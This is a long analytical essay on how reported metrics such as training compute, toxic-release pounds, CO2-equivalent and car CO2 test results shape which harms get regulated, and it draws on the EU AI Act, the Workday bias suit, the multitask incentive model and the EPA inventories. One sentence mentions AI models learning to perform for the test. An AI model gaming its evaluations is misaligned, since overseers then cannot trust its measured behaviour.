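# How the Choice of Reported Metrics Determines Which AI Harms Get Governed

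## How a reported number comes to steer regulation

Many rules for artificial intelligence (AI) depend on a number that companies report or that officials can work out for themselves. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and places heavier duties on the largest. It judges size mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must test them against deliberate attacks and report incidents, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers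 up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

A small model that ranks job applications might be trained with 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It would stay below the threshold even if it rejected every applicant over forty, because training compute doesn't measure age discrimination.

Derek Mobley alleged harm of this kind when he sued Workday, an American seller of personnel software, in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026), and that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). None of these claims depends on how much computation went into the software. Sellers reported in June that a federal judge had refused to dismiss them (*Workday AI bias case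 moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case that concerns age. In November Workday asked the court to break up that group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

A metric is a quantity or score, such as training compute, that firms report in a standard form so that others can compare firms, products or years. A disclosure regime is the law, standard or practice that determines who must report the metric, to whom, and with what consequence. An adjacent harm arises from the same activity the metric is used to track, but the metric does not capture it. Discrimination in hiring is an adjacent harm relative to training compute, since it also arises from building and selling AI. An adjacent harm is a blind spot if it goes unaddressed *because*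 no reported metric covers it. Establishing this requires evidence that the lack of a metric caused the neglect, in addition to showing that no metric exists.

### From measurement to rule

Someone first has to choose what to measure. Schools illustrate this more clearly than compute does, because most people have some idea of what a good teacher does, but nobody can observe "teacher quality" directly. In The Regulatory Review's *The Hidden Governance in AI*, Abigail Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan discuss EVAAS, a tool from the software company SAS that infers a teacher's quality from differences in students' test scores across years. The score is a proxy, a quantity people measure because they think it tracks something harder to measure, though it may track it badly. One teacher's score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 within a year. Jacobs and Mulligan argue that settling such a definition is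 already an act of governance, even when a vendor does it long before any official sees the tool. Training compute is also a proxy for what a model might be able to do.

The next step is to set a reporting boundary, which determines which activities count toward the figure, and a reporting threshold, below which a firm or model need not report or comply. Even a boundary question that looks technical can determine who is bound. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover models a company keeps in-house and never releases to the public. A firm below the threshold files nothing, so anyone who reads only the filings cannot tell a low harm from an unreported one.

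Once the unit and lines are set, the reports can be compared. Sociologists call this commensuration, the comparison of different things by a common metric. It lets a minister or a journalist rank two hundred schools without visiting any of them. It also leaves out whatever the unit does not measure. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that a single combined score for an AI system can hide a decline on one dimension behind a sharp improvement on another.

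Finally, the comparison comes to have consequences. These may be legal duties, such as the testing that the AI Act requires above its threshold. A number can also have consequences without a statute, as when administrators use scores to allocate money or decide which teachers to fire. The order can vary, since a legislature may decide on a duty first and then look for a number to trigger it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

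### Distortion and neglect

Two things can then go wrong. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving geography students answers to the statewide test of basic skills to improve the teacher's own performance rating. The scores went up but no longer measured what they had before. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) mention the episode in a footnote to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Goodhart's law describes this first kind of failure. The economist Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and the usual modern version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Issues in Science and Technology* calls the AI version the "measurement trap", in which developers and models learn to perform for the test.

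The critics of test-based pay whom Holmstrom and Milgrom had in mind worried that teachers would stop promoting curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, because the exams did not cover them. This can happen without cheating. The scores can be accurate and the pupils can have learned the basic skills, while the loss goes unmeasured.

Distortion and neglect need different remedies. A regulator can counter distortion by auditing the reports, changing the test or keeping its content secret. These steps improve the measurement of what the regime already measures, but they don't help with neglect, which would persist even with a perfect metric. *The New Politics of Numbers*, a survey of research on government by indicators, similarly distinguishes the limits of what measures capture from the gaming of measures. Debates on AI metrics often conflate the two problems, perhaps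 because a single rule can produce both.

### Why effort leaves the unmeasured harm

A firm under pressure to cut one harm could leave its efforts on other harms unchanged. The standard explanation for why it would neglect them instead is the multitask model, which the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out in 1991.

A principal, such as an employer, wants an agent to do several tasks. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each (*t*₁, *t*₂ and so on). This effort produces a benefit *B* for the principal and has a private cost *C* for the agent, which rises more and more steeply as effort increases. The principal sees only signals of effort, which contain random error. The signals are precise for some tasks and missing for others. The principal pays the agent a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured performance. Because the agent dislikes risk, incentive pay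 is expensive when the measures are noisy.

The result arises because agents must divide their attention between the tasks. In the central version of the model, the burden of work depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task makes the next hour on the other more burdensome. Agents are also willing to do some work without a bonus. Up to that point, they do not mind how they divide their time and will follow the principal's request.

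Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without some of that unmeasured care, the best contract is a flat fee, because any bonus for speed, however small, leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. This holds even if the contractor does not mind risk.

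A regulator can stand in for the homeowner, a firm for the contractor, and a penalty for the bonus. In this example, the firm has ten units of effort and causes two harms, A and B, each starting at ten units. One unit of effort removes one unit of either harm. Each unit of A costs the public €1 million, and each unit of B costs €3 million. With no penalty on either, the firm splits its effort evenly. The regulator, who can count A but not B, then charges the firm €500,000 for every unit of A that remains.

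| Situation | Effort on A | Effort on B | A remaining | B remaining | Public damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | €20 million |
| Penalty on A, effort fixed at ten | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | €30 million |
| Penalty on A, firm hires five more units | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 | €15 million |
| Best use of ten units | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | €10 million |

In the second row, the firm pays €2.5 million less in charges, but damage to the public has risen by half. Because the reported figure for A has fallen from five to zero, an evaluator who looked only at A would call the policy a complete success.

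The third row shows that the result depends heavily on the fixed budget. If the firm responds to the penalty by hiring, B gets no worse and everyone gains. The net effect therefore depends on *k*, the number of units of effort the firm withdraws from B for each unit it adds to A. Each unit added to A saves the public €1 million, while the effort withdrawn from B costs the public €3 million times *k*, so the penalty does net good only if *k* is below one third.

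Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula contains the same comparison. When the agent puts some effort into both tasks and the second task gives no signal, the best incentive on the first is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁² · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ₁² is the noise in the one available signal, and the C terms describe how effort on one task changes the marginal cost of effort on that task or the other. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the displacement rate *k*. The formula's denominator shrinks the incentive when the signal is noisy, and the numerator determines its sign. With the example's values of one and three, the incentive turns negative once *k* passes one third, and the regulator would do better with no penalty on A. The displacement rate can also be negative, when work on one task makes the other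 easier, as might happen at a firm whose monitoring equipment for A also picks up B. The incentive on A should then be stronger than A alone would justify.

Few regulators will want to stop penalising a harm they can measure because there is another they can't. The model suggests two other tools. Regulators can use constraints instead of incentives, by banning a practice or prescribing a procedure, much as employers restrict what staff may do on company time most tightly where performance is hard to assess. They can also separate the jobs, so that different people are responsible for the measured and unmeasured tasks. Neither tool requires a metric for B, although the regulator does have to know that B exists.

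Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence for the model comes from contracts, and they do not test it on regulated firms. Home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality, while commercial construction contracts, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, often do. Factories rarely pay piece rates, and those that do often check quality carefully. These patterns fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom note, for example, that homeowners change their designs so often that a deadline clause would mean little. Readers also cannot use the theory to determine whether a particular AI developer's safety budget is closer to the second row of the table or the third.

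### Where the numbers come from

The model also starts from a situation in which someone already measures A and no one measures B. Sociologists and historians of quantification have studied how such situations arise.

*A Sociology of Quantification* (Espeland and Stevens, 2008) treats making and communicating numbers as a social activity with five aspects: the work it takes, how people react to being measured, the discipline numbers impose, the authority they carry from one use to another, and their visual appeal. Counting requires categories, forms and staff, so a harm may lack a number simply because nobody paid for one. Because numbers carry authority between uses, a figure that engineers devised for their own purposes can end up in a statute. *Trust in Numbers* (1995), by the historian Theodore Porter, argues that officials turn to quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgement,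 because a numerical rule looks impartial and shields a weak agency from charges of favouritism. On that view, a numerical threshold can appeal to officials for reasons that have little to do with how well it tracks harm.

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations respond by making their performance auditable, often with damaging side effects. These side effects support the worry that unmeasured harms are neglected. But the origin of auditing in political demand also suggests a rival explanation, that political priorities determine both what is measured and what is regulated. On this account, legislators who fear catastrophic misuse of large models will commission a measure of large models and regulate by it, while a harm they care less about will get neither a measure nor a rule. Metrics and rules would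 then occur together without one causing the other, and supplying a missing metric would change little.

Hiring gives this rival explanation some support. American law prohibits age discrimination whether or not anyone publishes a figure for it, and Mobley's case is proceeding on that basis. The AI Act classifies recruitment tools as high-risk because of their use, regardless of compute. Measures for hiring systems were also available, and Issues in Science and Technology lists several, including whether selection rates are equal across groups. So the law can regulate a harm without requiring anyone to report a metric for it, even when one is available. The two explanations are also compatible, since politics may determine which metric is chosen at first, and the metric may then determine where firms put their effort long after the original priorities have changed.

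Judging whether a metric shaped regulation requires asking four questions about each regime: what it counted, what obligation followed, what behaviour changed, and which adjacent harms were neither counted nor covered by an obligation. Dates help with the first two, because a metric that existed for years before anyone proposed a rule is better evidence that numbers influence regulation than one a legislature ordered for the purpose. A change in behaviour that begins with reporting and is limited to what must be reported suggests that the metric caused it, since a general shift in public concern would also affect unreported activity. An adjacent harm that was neither counted nor covered is only a possible blind spot, because legislators may have known about it and decided to leave it alone.

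## Toxic releases and greenhouse gases in US pollution reports

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that also handled the chemical in West Virginia. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which was meant to help American towns prepare for such accidents. Late in the drafting, a few senators and their staff added a requirement that factories report the toxic chemicals they routinely release, mostly deliberately and legally. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, follow the resulting public database, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), through its first decade.

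Few people expected much from the TRI. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would have to run the database, took little interest, and so did most environmental groups. Publishing figures seemed weak compared with legal limits backed by penalties, but few such limits existed for toxic chemicals. By 1986 federal regulators had final testing rules for only 26 existing chemicals and had restricted just one class as an unreasonable risk, the chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans. Nobody knew how much of each chemical went where across the country. Because its figures came before most of the rules, the TRI is a fairly good test of whether publishing figures influences regulation.

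### What factories had to report

The 1986 law covered manufacturers in named industries. It exempted plants with fewer than ten full-time employees, and plants that in a year made or processed no more than 25,000 pounds of chemicals on a government list and used no more than 10,000 pounds in any other way. Each covered plant files a standard form every year for each listed chemical, giving the pounds it released into the air, into water, onto land and into underground wells. The EPA publishes each plant's results.

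Both weights refer to how much a plant handles, not how much escapes. A workshop that uses 9,000 pounds of a cleaning solvent and lets all of it evaporate does not have to report, but a plant that processes 30,000 pounds in sealed pipes and loses 50 does.

To keep costs down, Congress let firms estimate their releases instead of measuring them and choose among estimation methods, so the data are rough. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, notes that some plants reported a total smaller than the sum of their own releases to air, water and land. The EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants.

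The TRI did let readers compare plants. Every plant used the same form every year, so a journalist could rank the factories in a county, and a company could not easily plead confidentiality. Executives had to add up the figures for all their plants and sign the reports, and Graham and Miller write that many had never before looked at a company-wide total. The form also covered air, water and land, so readers could see when a plant stopped venting a chemical and buried it instead. A figure for air pollution alone would have shown that change as an improvement.

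### The first totals and the long decline

In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, estimated that 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals went into the country's air each year. He later recalled that industry "went haywire" and denounced the figure as paranoia. The first TRI reports put toxic air releases at 2.7 billion pounds, about 34 times his estimate. That total included some chemicals that the EPA later took off the list, and Bui says that specialists widely regard the data for 1987, the first year, as unreliable, but neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the difference.

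Graham and Miller argue that these totals added momentum to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which required new controls on toxic air emissions. The timing fits, since the reports came out before the law passed, but Waxman was pressing the issue before the inventory existed, so the totals cannot have created the political will by themselves. They probably helped by settling the dispute over how much was being released, because the figures came from the companies.

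Reported releases then fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999, counting only the chemicals and industries included in the reports throughout. Most of the drop came early, as reported releases fell by 37% in the first five years, 10% in the next five and 4% in the last year.

The pattern of the decline suggests that firms favored quick changes. Each year's data produced national and local lists of the top polluters, and executives who decided to act wanted above all to be off the list before the next one appeared. Better cleaning and maintenance, or swapping one chemical for another, could achieve this quickly, while redesigning a product or process took longer and cost more. In 1999, only about 23% of manufacturing plants reported any effort to cut toxic waste at its source, the method federal policy ranks first.

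Attention to the plants at the top of the list may also explain why, from 1995 to 1997, plants that started with more than 100,000 pounds of releases and transfers reported a 7% decrease, while plants that started with less reported a 4% increase. Some of this gap would appear in any such comparison, because a plant with an unusually high total in 1995 is placed in the high group and will tend to report a lower total two years later whatever its managers do.

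The headline figure also covered only a small part of manufacturers' toxic waste. In 1999 they released about 10% of it, recycled about 43% and treated about 32%. Total waste rose 5% between 1991 and 1999, but manufacturing output rose 48%, so waste per unit of output fell by roughly 29%. A reader could accurately describe the 1990s as a decade of falling releases, rising total waste or falling waste per unit of output, depending on the metric.

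### What a pound leaves out

The TRI totals releases by weight, so a pound of a mild irritant counts as much as a pound of a potent carcinogen. Suppose one factory, North, releases a million pounds of a mild solvent, and another, South, releases 10,000 pounds of a chemical a thousand times as toxic per pound. North then cuts its releases by a fifth while South doubles its own.

| | Pounds before | Pounds after | Toxicity-weighted before | Toxicity-weighted after |
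|---|---|---|---|---|
| North (weight 1) | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| South (weight 1,000) | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| Total | 1,010,000 | 820,000 | 11,000,000 | 20,800,000 |

Reported releases fall by 19%, while the toxicity-weighted total rises by 89%. North tops the list of polluters in both years, and South's managers face no pressure.

Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, launched a website called Scorecard in 1998 to address the problem. It merged the TRI with other public databases, let visitors look up factories by postcode, and ranked chemicals by a controversial score that combined toxicity with exposure. Almost as soon as the site opened, the president of the Chemical Manufacturers' Association warned its members that they would have to make further cuts.

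The EPA addresses this problem with a computer model called Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators, which multiplies each reported release by a toxicity weight and by estimates of how much of the chemical reaches people and how many people it reaches. Including the number of people can change the ranking again. If 10,000 people live within range of North and only 100 within range of South, and each person takes in the same share of what the plant releases, North's initial score is ten times South's. After the changes in the example, the factories' combined score is 9% lower, whereas the two earlier measures showed a 19% improvement and an 89% worsening.

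The model ranks releases for closer study and does not predict how many people will fall ill. It relies on plants' reports, so it misses any release that nobody reported. Congress could hardly have required such weights in 1986, when scientists knew little about the relative danger of most chemicals on the list. As late as 1998, only 55% of the listed chemicals had been tested for toxicity.

The missing weights probably did less damage than the example suggests. From 1995 to 1999, releases of the roughly 165 known or suspected carcinogens on the list fell by 16%, according to Graham and Miller, while releases of all TRI chemicals fell by 7%. Either managers or their regulators were paying attention to toxicity, even though the form did not cover it. A few companies had built their own weights. ICI, a chemicals group, calculated an "environmental burden" for its emissions from factors such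 as their potential to form acid rain.

But the carcinogen total is also a sum of pounds, so it doesn't account for how toxic each chemical is. Of the three chemicals that made up more than half of it, dichloromethane fell by 40%, while styrene rose by 26% and formaldehyde by 22%. Whether the group as a whole became less dangerous depends on the relative toxicity of those three.

### Sources and chemicals outside the boundary

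Which sources had to report mattered at least as much as the unit they reported in. In 1998 the EPA attributed 41% of toxic air pollution to vehicles, 35% to small businesses and other scattered sources, and 24% to manufacturers and other large sources. So at its start the TRI covered at most about a quarter of the toxic air pollution that had alarmed Waxman.

The government regulated some pollution sources that the TRI left out. Federal law had limited the exhaust of new cars since the 1968 model year, and in 1993 the EPA set standards for the solvent that dry cleaners use, although dry cleaners file no TRI reports. Officials could learn about these sources in other ways and regulate them under other laws. Three quarters of toxic air pollution lay outside the TRI, but we can infer little from that alone about how much of it went ungoverned.

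Metal mines and electric utilities make a harder case. They did not report until 1998, and when they did, they overwhelmed everyone else. Graham and Miller give these figures for 1999:

| Reporting industry | Facilities | Releases (pounds) | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original manufacturers | about 20,700 | 2.3 billion | air emissions (50%) |
| Metal mines | 108 | 4.0 billion | disposal on their own land (99%) |
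| Electric utilities | 625 | 1.2 billion | air emissions (more than 73%) |

For a decade, official reports described a national decline in toxic releases but left out about two thirds of the pounds that the wider inventory later recorded. The average mine released 37 million pounds, more than 300 times as much as the average manufacturer.

Adding the mines made the reports more complete, but it also made total pounds a worse measure of harm. Much of the mines' total is metal in waste rock, which miners dig up to reach the ore and leave on site. The metal can leach into water, and arsenic is among the main ingredients, but a pound of copper in a rock pile does not threaten people in the way that a pound of hydrochloric acid from a chimney does. In 1999 one facility retired a leach pad, a lined heap on which miners dissolve metal out of ore, and reported a one-time release of 505 million pounds.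 That is more than a fifth of what all 20,700 manufacturers released that year. This one entry accounts for the newly added industries' entire increase, but a reader who watched only the national total would have concluded that those industries were getting dirtier.

The mining industry challenged the boundary in court. In January 2001 a federal judge in Colorado ruled that miners do not "manufacture" the toxic chemicals that their work releases from rock, and so did not have to report them. The dispute was over the meaning of that word, and the ruling changed what mines had to report without removing any of the rock or arsenic.

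The reports also covered only listed chemicals. Congress had taken a shortcut in the 1986 law by combining two lists that officials in New Jersey and Maryland had drawn up for their own purposes. A manufacturer could therefore improve its figures by replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one, even if the replacement was more toxic. The form would not have revealed the swap, because Congress had not required plants to report which chemicals they used. Industry groups repeatedly defeated attempts to add that requirement, citing trade secrets and paperwork.

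The best evidence on whether firms did this comes from oil refineries. Bui matched TRI reports to confidential census data on what individual refineries bought and sold, and found that they had not cleaned up by switching away from listed inputs or by changing their products. The result may not apply to other industries, because Bui chose refineries partly for their limited ability to substitute. They have to process crude oil, while a furniture maker choosing among paint strippers has more freedom to switch.

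The EPA's remedy was to add almost 300 chemicals to the list in 1995, including more than 150 pesticides, which roughly doubled its length. Over the next four years, releases of chemicals on the longer list fell by 8% overall and by more than 20% to the air, but discharges to surface water rose by 32% and disposal on plants' own land rose by 14%. Pollution may have moved from the air, the most watched route, to water and land, but at least part of the increase on land had another cause. When the EPA telephoned the plants involved, it learned that a large metals recycler had raised its prices between 1995 and 1997, and its customers had sent their scrap to landfills instead.

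### How much of the decline was real

A plant can drop out of the TRI without closing. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 8,000 pounds, then uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases 7,500. Its use is now below the 10,000-pound threshold, so it files no report. Its contribution to the national total falls from 8,000 pounds to zero, although its releases fell by only 500 pounds.

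*What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts's reported releases may reflect plants that stopped reporting because of the reporting thresholds. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups from cleanest to dirtiest, ignoring the thresholds put plants in the wrong group up to 45% of the time.

Both figures are upper limits for one state. A plant that falls below the threshold may also have cut its use of the chemical, which is a real gain even if the published figure exaggerates it. Sorting plants at random into four equal groups would be wrong 75% of the time, so the published rankings still carried some information, though less than a newspaper's list of the ten worst polluters would suggest.

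Companies could also reduce their figures by describing the same activity differently. A plant might report a process as on-site recycling one year and reclassify it the next as "in-process recovery", which the TRI does not count. The instructions did not define the term, so each plant applied its own definition. Graham and Miller report that Natan and Miller, in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (1998), attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to paper changes of this sort. Catherine Miller worked on both studies.

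A new way of estimating or measuring emissions could raise or lower a firm's reported figures without any change in what it released. When the pulp and paper industry adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills' reported air emissions of methanol rose tenfold. In the early years of reporting, companies that replaced cautiously high estimates with measurements may have shown sudden improvements that never happened.

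Bennear's 40% and Natan and Miller's half together support the conclusion that a substantial share of the published decline came from changes in who reported and how. They can't be added to show that almost nothing improved, because Bennear's figure is an upper bound for releases in Massachusetts, while Natan and Miller's covers waste nationwide, most of which plants never release.

It remains unclear whether disclosure caused the part of the decline that did happen. Nobody tracked toxic releases before 1987, so researchers can't compare the trends before and after reporting began. Bui approached the question indirectly, by asking which refineries had cut their releases most.

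The refineries with lower toxic releases tended to be those under the heaviest pressure from ordinary regulation. The Clean Air Act sets limits for a few common pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide and soot. Refineries that spent more on controlling those pollutants also released fewer toxic chemicals, and the strictness of local rules for those pollutants affected toxic releases too. Refineries in states with their own targets for toxic reduction were cleaner than those elsewhere. Bui concludes that disclosure may have contributed, but that much of the improvement was a by-product of rules aimed at other pollutants.

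In the terms of Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model, this is negative displacement, because effort to reduce the regulated harm also reduced an unregulated one. Equipment that a refinery installed to meet one limit also caught pollutants that no limit covered. Refineries emit both kinds of pollutant from the same tanks, furnaces and leaking valves, so the same effect is not guaranteed in other industries.

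Bui also questioned a popular account that disclosure works because investors punish polluters. Hamilton (1995) and Konar and Cohen (1997) had found that the share prices of companies with high releases fell when the EPA published the data. But the EPA publishes every company's data on the same day, and many share prices fall together when the stock market has a bad day. Treating each company as a separate piece of evidence therefore makes a chance movement look significant. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant effect on oil companies' share prices. Bui and Mayer (2002) also did not find that TRI reports changed house prices in Massachusetts.

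Shareholders and home buyers may not have reacted to the reports, but Bui suggests that state and local governments most likely did, by using them to write stricter rules. By 2004 some 35 states had expanded right-to-know laws of their own. If Bui is right, the reported numbers did influence regulation, but through officials with legal powers much more than through shame or the market. The evidence comes from comparing states, though, and states that set toxic targets may differ in other ways, such as having voters who would have demanded cleaner refineries anyway.

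Individual plants could also change the national figures for reasons unrelated to disclosure. Three pulp and paper mills had accounted for 40% of the reduction in toxic discharges to surface water since 1988. One had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed equipment under a legal settlement with the EPA.

### Greenhouse gas reports

The EPA runs a second inventory, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which avoids the TRI's problem of measuring releases in pounds. Congress ordered it in 2008, and it began collecting data in 2010 (ESG Post, *US EPA extends greenhouse gas reporting deadline to October 2026*). It collects reports from industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, suppliers whose fuels or gases would emit that much, and facilities that inject carbon dioxide underground (J. J. Keller,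 *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline*, 2026). About 8,200 organisations file each year (National Association of Manufacturers, *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*).

To calculate "carbon dioxide equivalent", the EPA multiplies the weight of each gas by its global warming potential, the warming it causes relative to the same weight of carbon dioxide. The TRI does not weight releases by harm in this way. Weighting is much easier for greenhouse gases, because they all cause the same kind of damage and it doesn't matter where they are released, while the harm from a toxic chemical depends on who breathes it.

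Updating even a good weight can change which sites have to report. EPA's *Rulemaking Notices for GHG Reporting* records that the agency updated its warming potentials in April 2024, raising methane's from 25 to 28. A site that emits 950 tons of methane a year, and nothing else, would go from 23,750 to 26,600 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, crossing the reporting threshold without emitting any more gas.

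Methods of estimation matter more. In May 2024 the EPA revised its rules for how oil and gas companies calculate their methane emissions, to fill gaps in the data. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) describes the industry's reaction, using documents that the National Security Archive, a research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One consultant predicted in 2025 that some companies' reported methane would rise between four and ten times. Another, in spring 2026, expected a rise of about 16%. The gas producer EQT has named the new method as one reason its reported emissions rose in 2025. Like the TRI's paper changes, the new method changes reported figures without any change in actual emissions, but it raises them instead of lowering them and is meant to make them more accurate.

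In November 2024 the EPA issued a rule for a Waste Emissions Charge, which would have charged oil and gas facilities based on the methane they reported. Congress overturned the rule in March 2025, before any company had to file under it.

Many oil and gas companies nevertheless asked the EPA publicly to keep the reporting programme, while Santarsiero found that the industry lobbied privately to weaken its methane rules. An energy analyst had told a trade meeting in 2023 that the revision would be a "major PR headache" with investors. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, said that oil executives prefer weak rules they already meet to no rules, because opposing every rule would show how little the public can trust them. One would also expect companies to act this way if they value having an official emissions figure and want it to be low.

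### Withdrawing the numbers

Governments can also stop collecting figures they once required. In December 2006 the EPA allowed more plants to file a short TRI form, which names a chemical but gives no quantities. For most chemicals, a plant could previously use the form only if its waste totalled no more than 500 pounds a year. The new rule raised the limit to 5,000 pounds, provided the plant released no more than 2,000 of them. The agency presented the change as a way to reduce paperwork. A plant that released 1,900 pounds of a solvent could now leave the amount out of its report, so the totals would not include it and neighbours could not look it up. Congress reversed the rule in a spending law in March 2009, and the EPA restored the old limits that year.

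The present attempt is far larger. The EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, published on 16 September 2025, proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most kinds of source. E&E News' *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* reports that the proposal covers 46 of 47 categories. The exception is petroleum and natural gas, because Congress required that reporting in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. A budget law that President Trump signed in 2025 puts that reporting on hold until 2034. The EPA's proposal would also end reporting by natural gas distributors.

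As of 22 October 2026 the proposal was not final. In February, EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline for 2025 emissions from 31 March to 30 October and left the rest of the proposal to "one or more subsequent final actions". *Planned Treasury rule change could hide billions in CO2 tax credit claims*, an analysis from the energy-finance institute IEEFA, says that the agency gave notice on 14 October of a further six-month extension because it was having difficulty moving the reporting companies to other systems. That would put the deadline around the end of April 2027. The duty to report still exists, but no company has yet been required to report its 2025 emissions.

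The EPA, quoted by ESG Post, argues for repeal on the grounds that the programme "has no material impact on improving human health and the environment". The Attorneys General of North Dakota and 22 other states (2025) wrote to support the proposal. The manufacturers' association had asked for the first delay.

Taken literally, the agency's sentence is a claim about whether metrics matter, and it is not absurd, because reporting carbon dioxide emissions does not by itself reduce them. Bui's study of refineries suggests that disclosure reduces pollution mainly when regulators act on it, so if regulators have decided not to act, the reports will achieve much less.

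In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, mainly on the ground that it had lacked the legal authority to make the finding (Greenberg Traurig, *Regulatory Reset*). On 14 September it repealed most of its 2024 limits on power plants' greenhouse gases and proposed to repeal the rest (EPA 2026). It cited cost and technology that is not available at the necessary scale, and did not argue that the emissions were unknown.

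This sequence favours the rival explanation, that political priorities determine both the metric and the rule. Power plants had reported their greenhouse gases under the programme for more than a decade, in a unit that tracks the harm well, and the limits were removed while the plants were still reporting. The TRI's first totals helped to get a law passed in 1990, when Congress was already inclined to pass one. Washington had no similar inclination in 2026, and the emissions data could not create one.

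Yet people can come to use a reported number for reasons unrelated to its original purpose. American companies that capture and store carbon dioxide can claim a tax credit of $85 a ton, or $180 if they take the gas directly from the air. To claim it, they must report each year to the EPA how much they have stored, and the EPA reviews those reports and publishes the parts that are not confidential. The credit has no cap, and IEEFA notes that the published data are all the public sees about a claim. With the reporting programme in doubt, the Treasury issued a substitute procedure in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. If the repeal goes through, the companies that claim the credit will decide how much of this information to publish.

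## European car rules that counted carbon dioxide and missed nitrogen oxides

European carmakers report how much each new model emits per kilometre in a laboratory test that it must pass before going on sale. In the late 1990s, the carbon dioxide result became the basis of European climate policy for cars. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, promised the European Commission in 1998 that the average new car would emit 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The industry missed that target, so the EU set binding ones of 130 grams for 2015 and 95 grams for 2021 (del Rosal, 2021, *European dieselization*).

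Carmakers reached 130 grams two years early, partly by selling more diesels. A diesel car emits less carbon dioxide than an equivalent petrol car but more nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage the lungs and help form ozone and fine particles. The EU also limited NOx, and carmakers reported those emissions from the same test.

### Carbon and NOx from the same engine

A petrol engine lights its fuel with a spark, while a diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite the fuel. The higher compression gets more work from the fuel. The engine also takes in more air than the fuel needs to burn, and in the heat some of the spare oxygen combines with nitrogen from the air to form nitrogen oxides (NOx). Petrol cars remove most of their NOx with a catalytic converter, but this method works only when the exhaust contains almost no spare oxygen. Diesels need extra equipment that adds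 to the price of the car, such as a trap that collects NOx or a system that sprays a urea solution into the exhaust.

Diesel's carbon advantage is smaller than its fuel economy suggests, because a litre of diesel contains about 14% more carbon than a litre of petrol. Cames and Helmers (2013), in *Critical evaluation of the European diesel car boom*, cite a comparison of 16 diesel models with their petrol equivalents, in which the diesels were 35% more fuel-efficient but emitted only 15% less carbon dioxide. Linn (2016), in *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies*, puts the difference at about 20% for otherwise identical cars.

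The diesel and petrol cars that people bought differed in more than fuel. Between 2001 and 2011, the engine power of new diesels rose by 22%, while that of new petrol cars rose by 7.5%. By 2010, the average new diesel emitted only 1.5% less carbon dioxide than the average new petrol car, even on the official figures.

### How policy favoured diesel

In the early 1990s, about a tenth of the cars on European roads were diesels. Diesel's share of new cars more than doubled after 1995 and reached 58% in 2011. Japan had started from a similar position, but by 2010 diesels made up only 1.4% of its cars.

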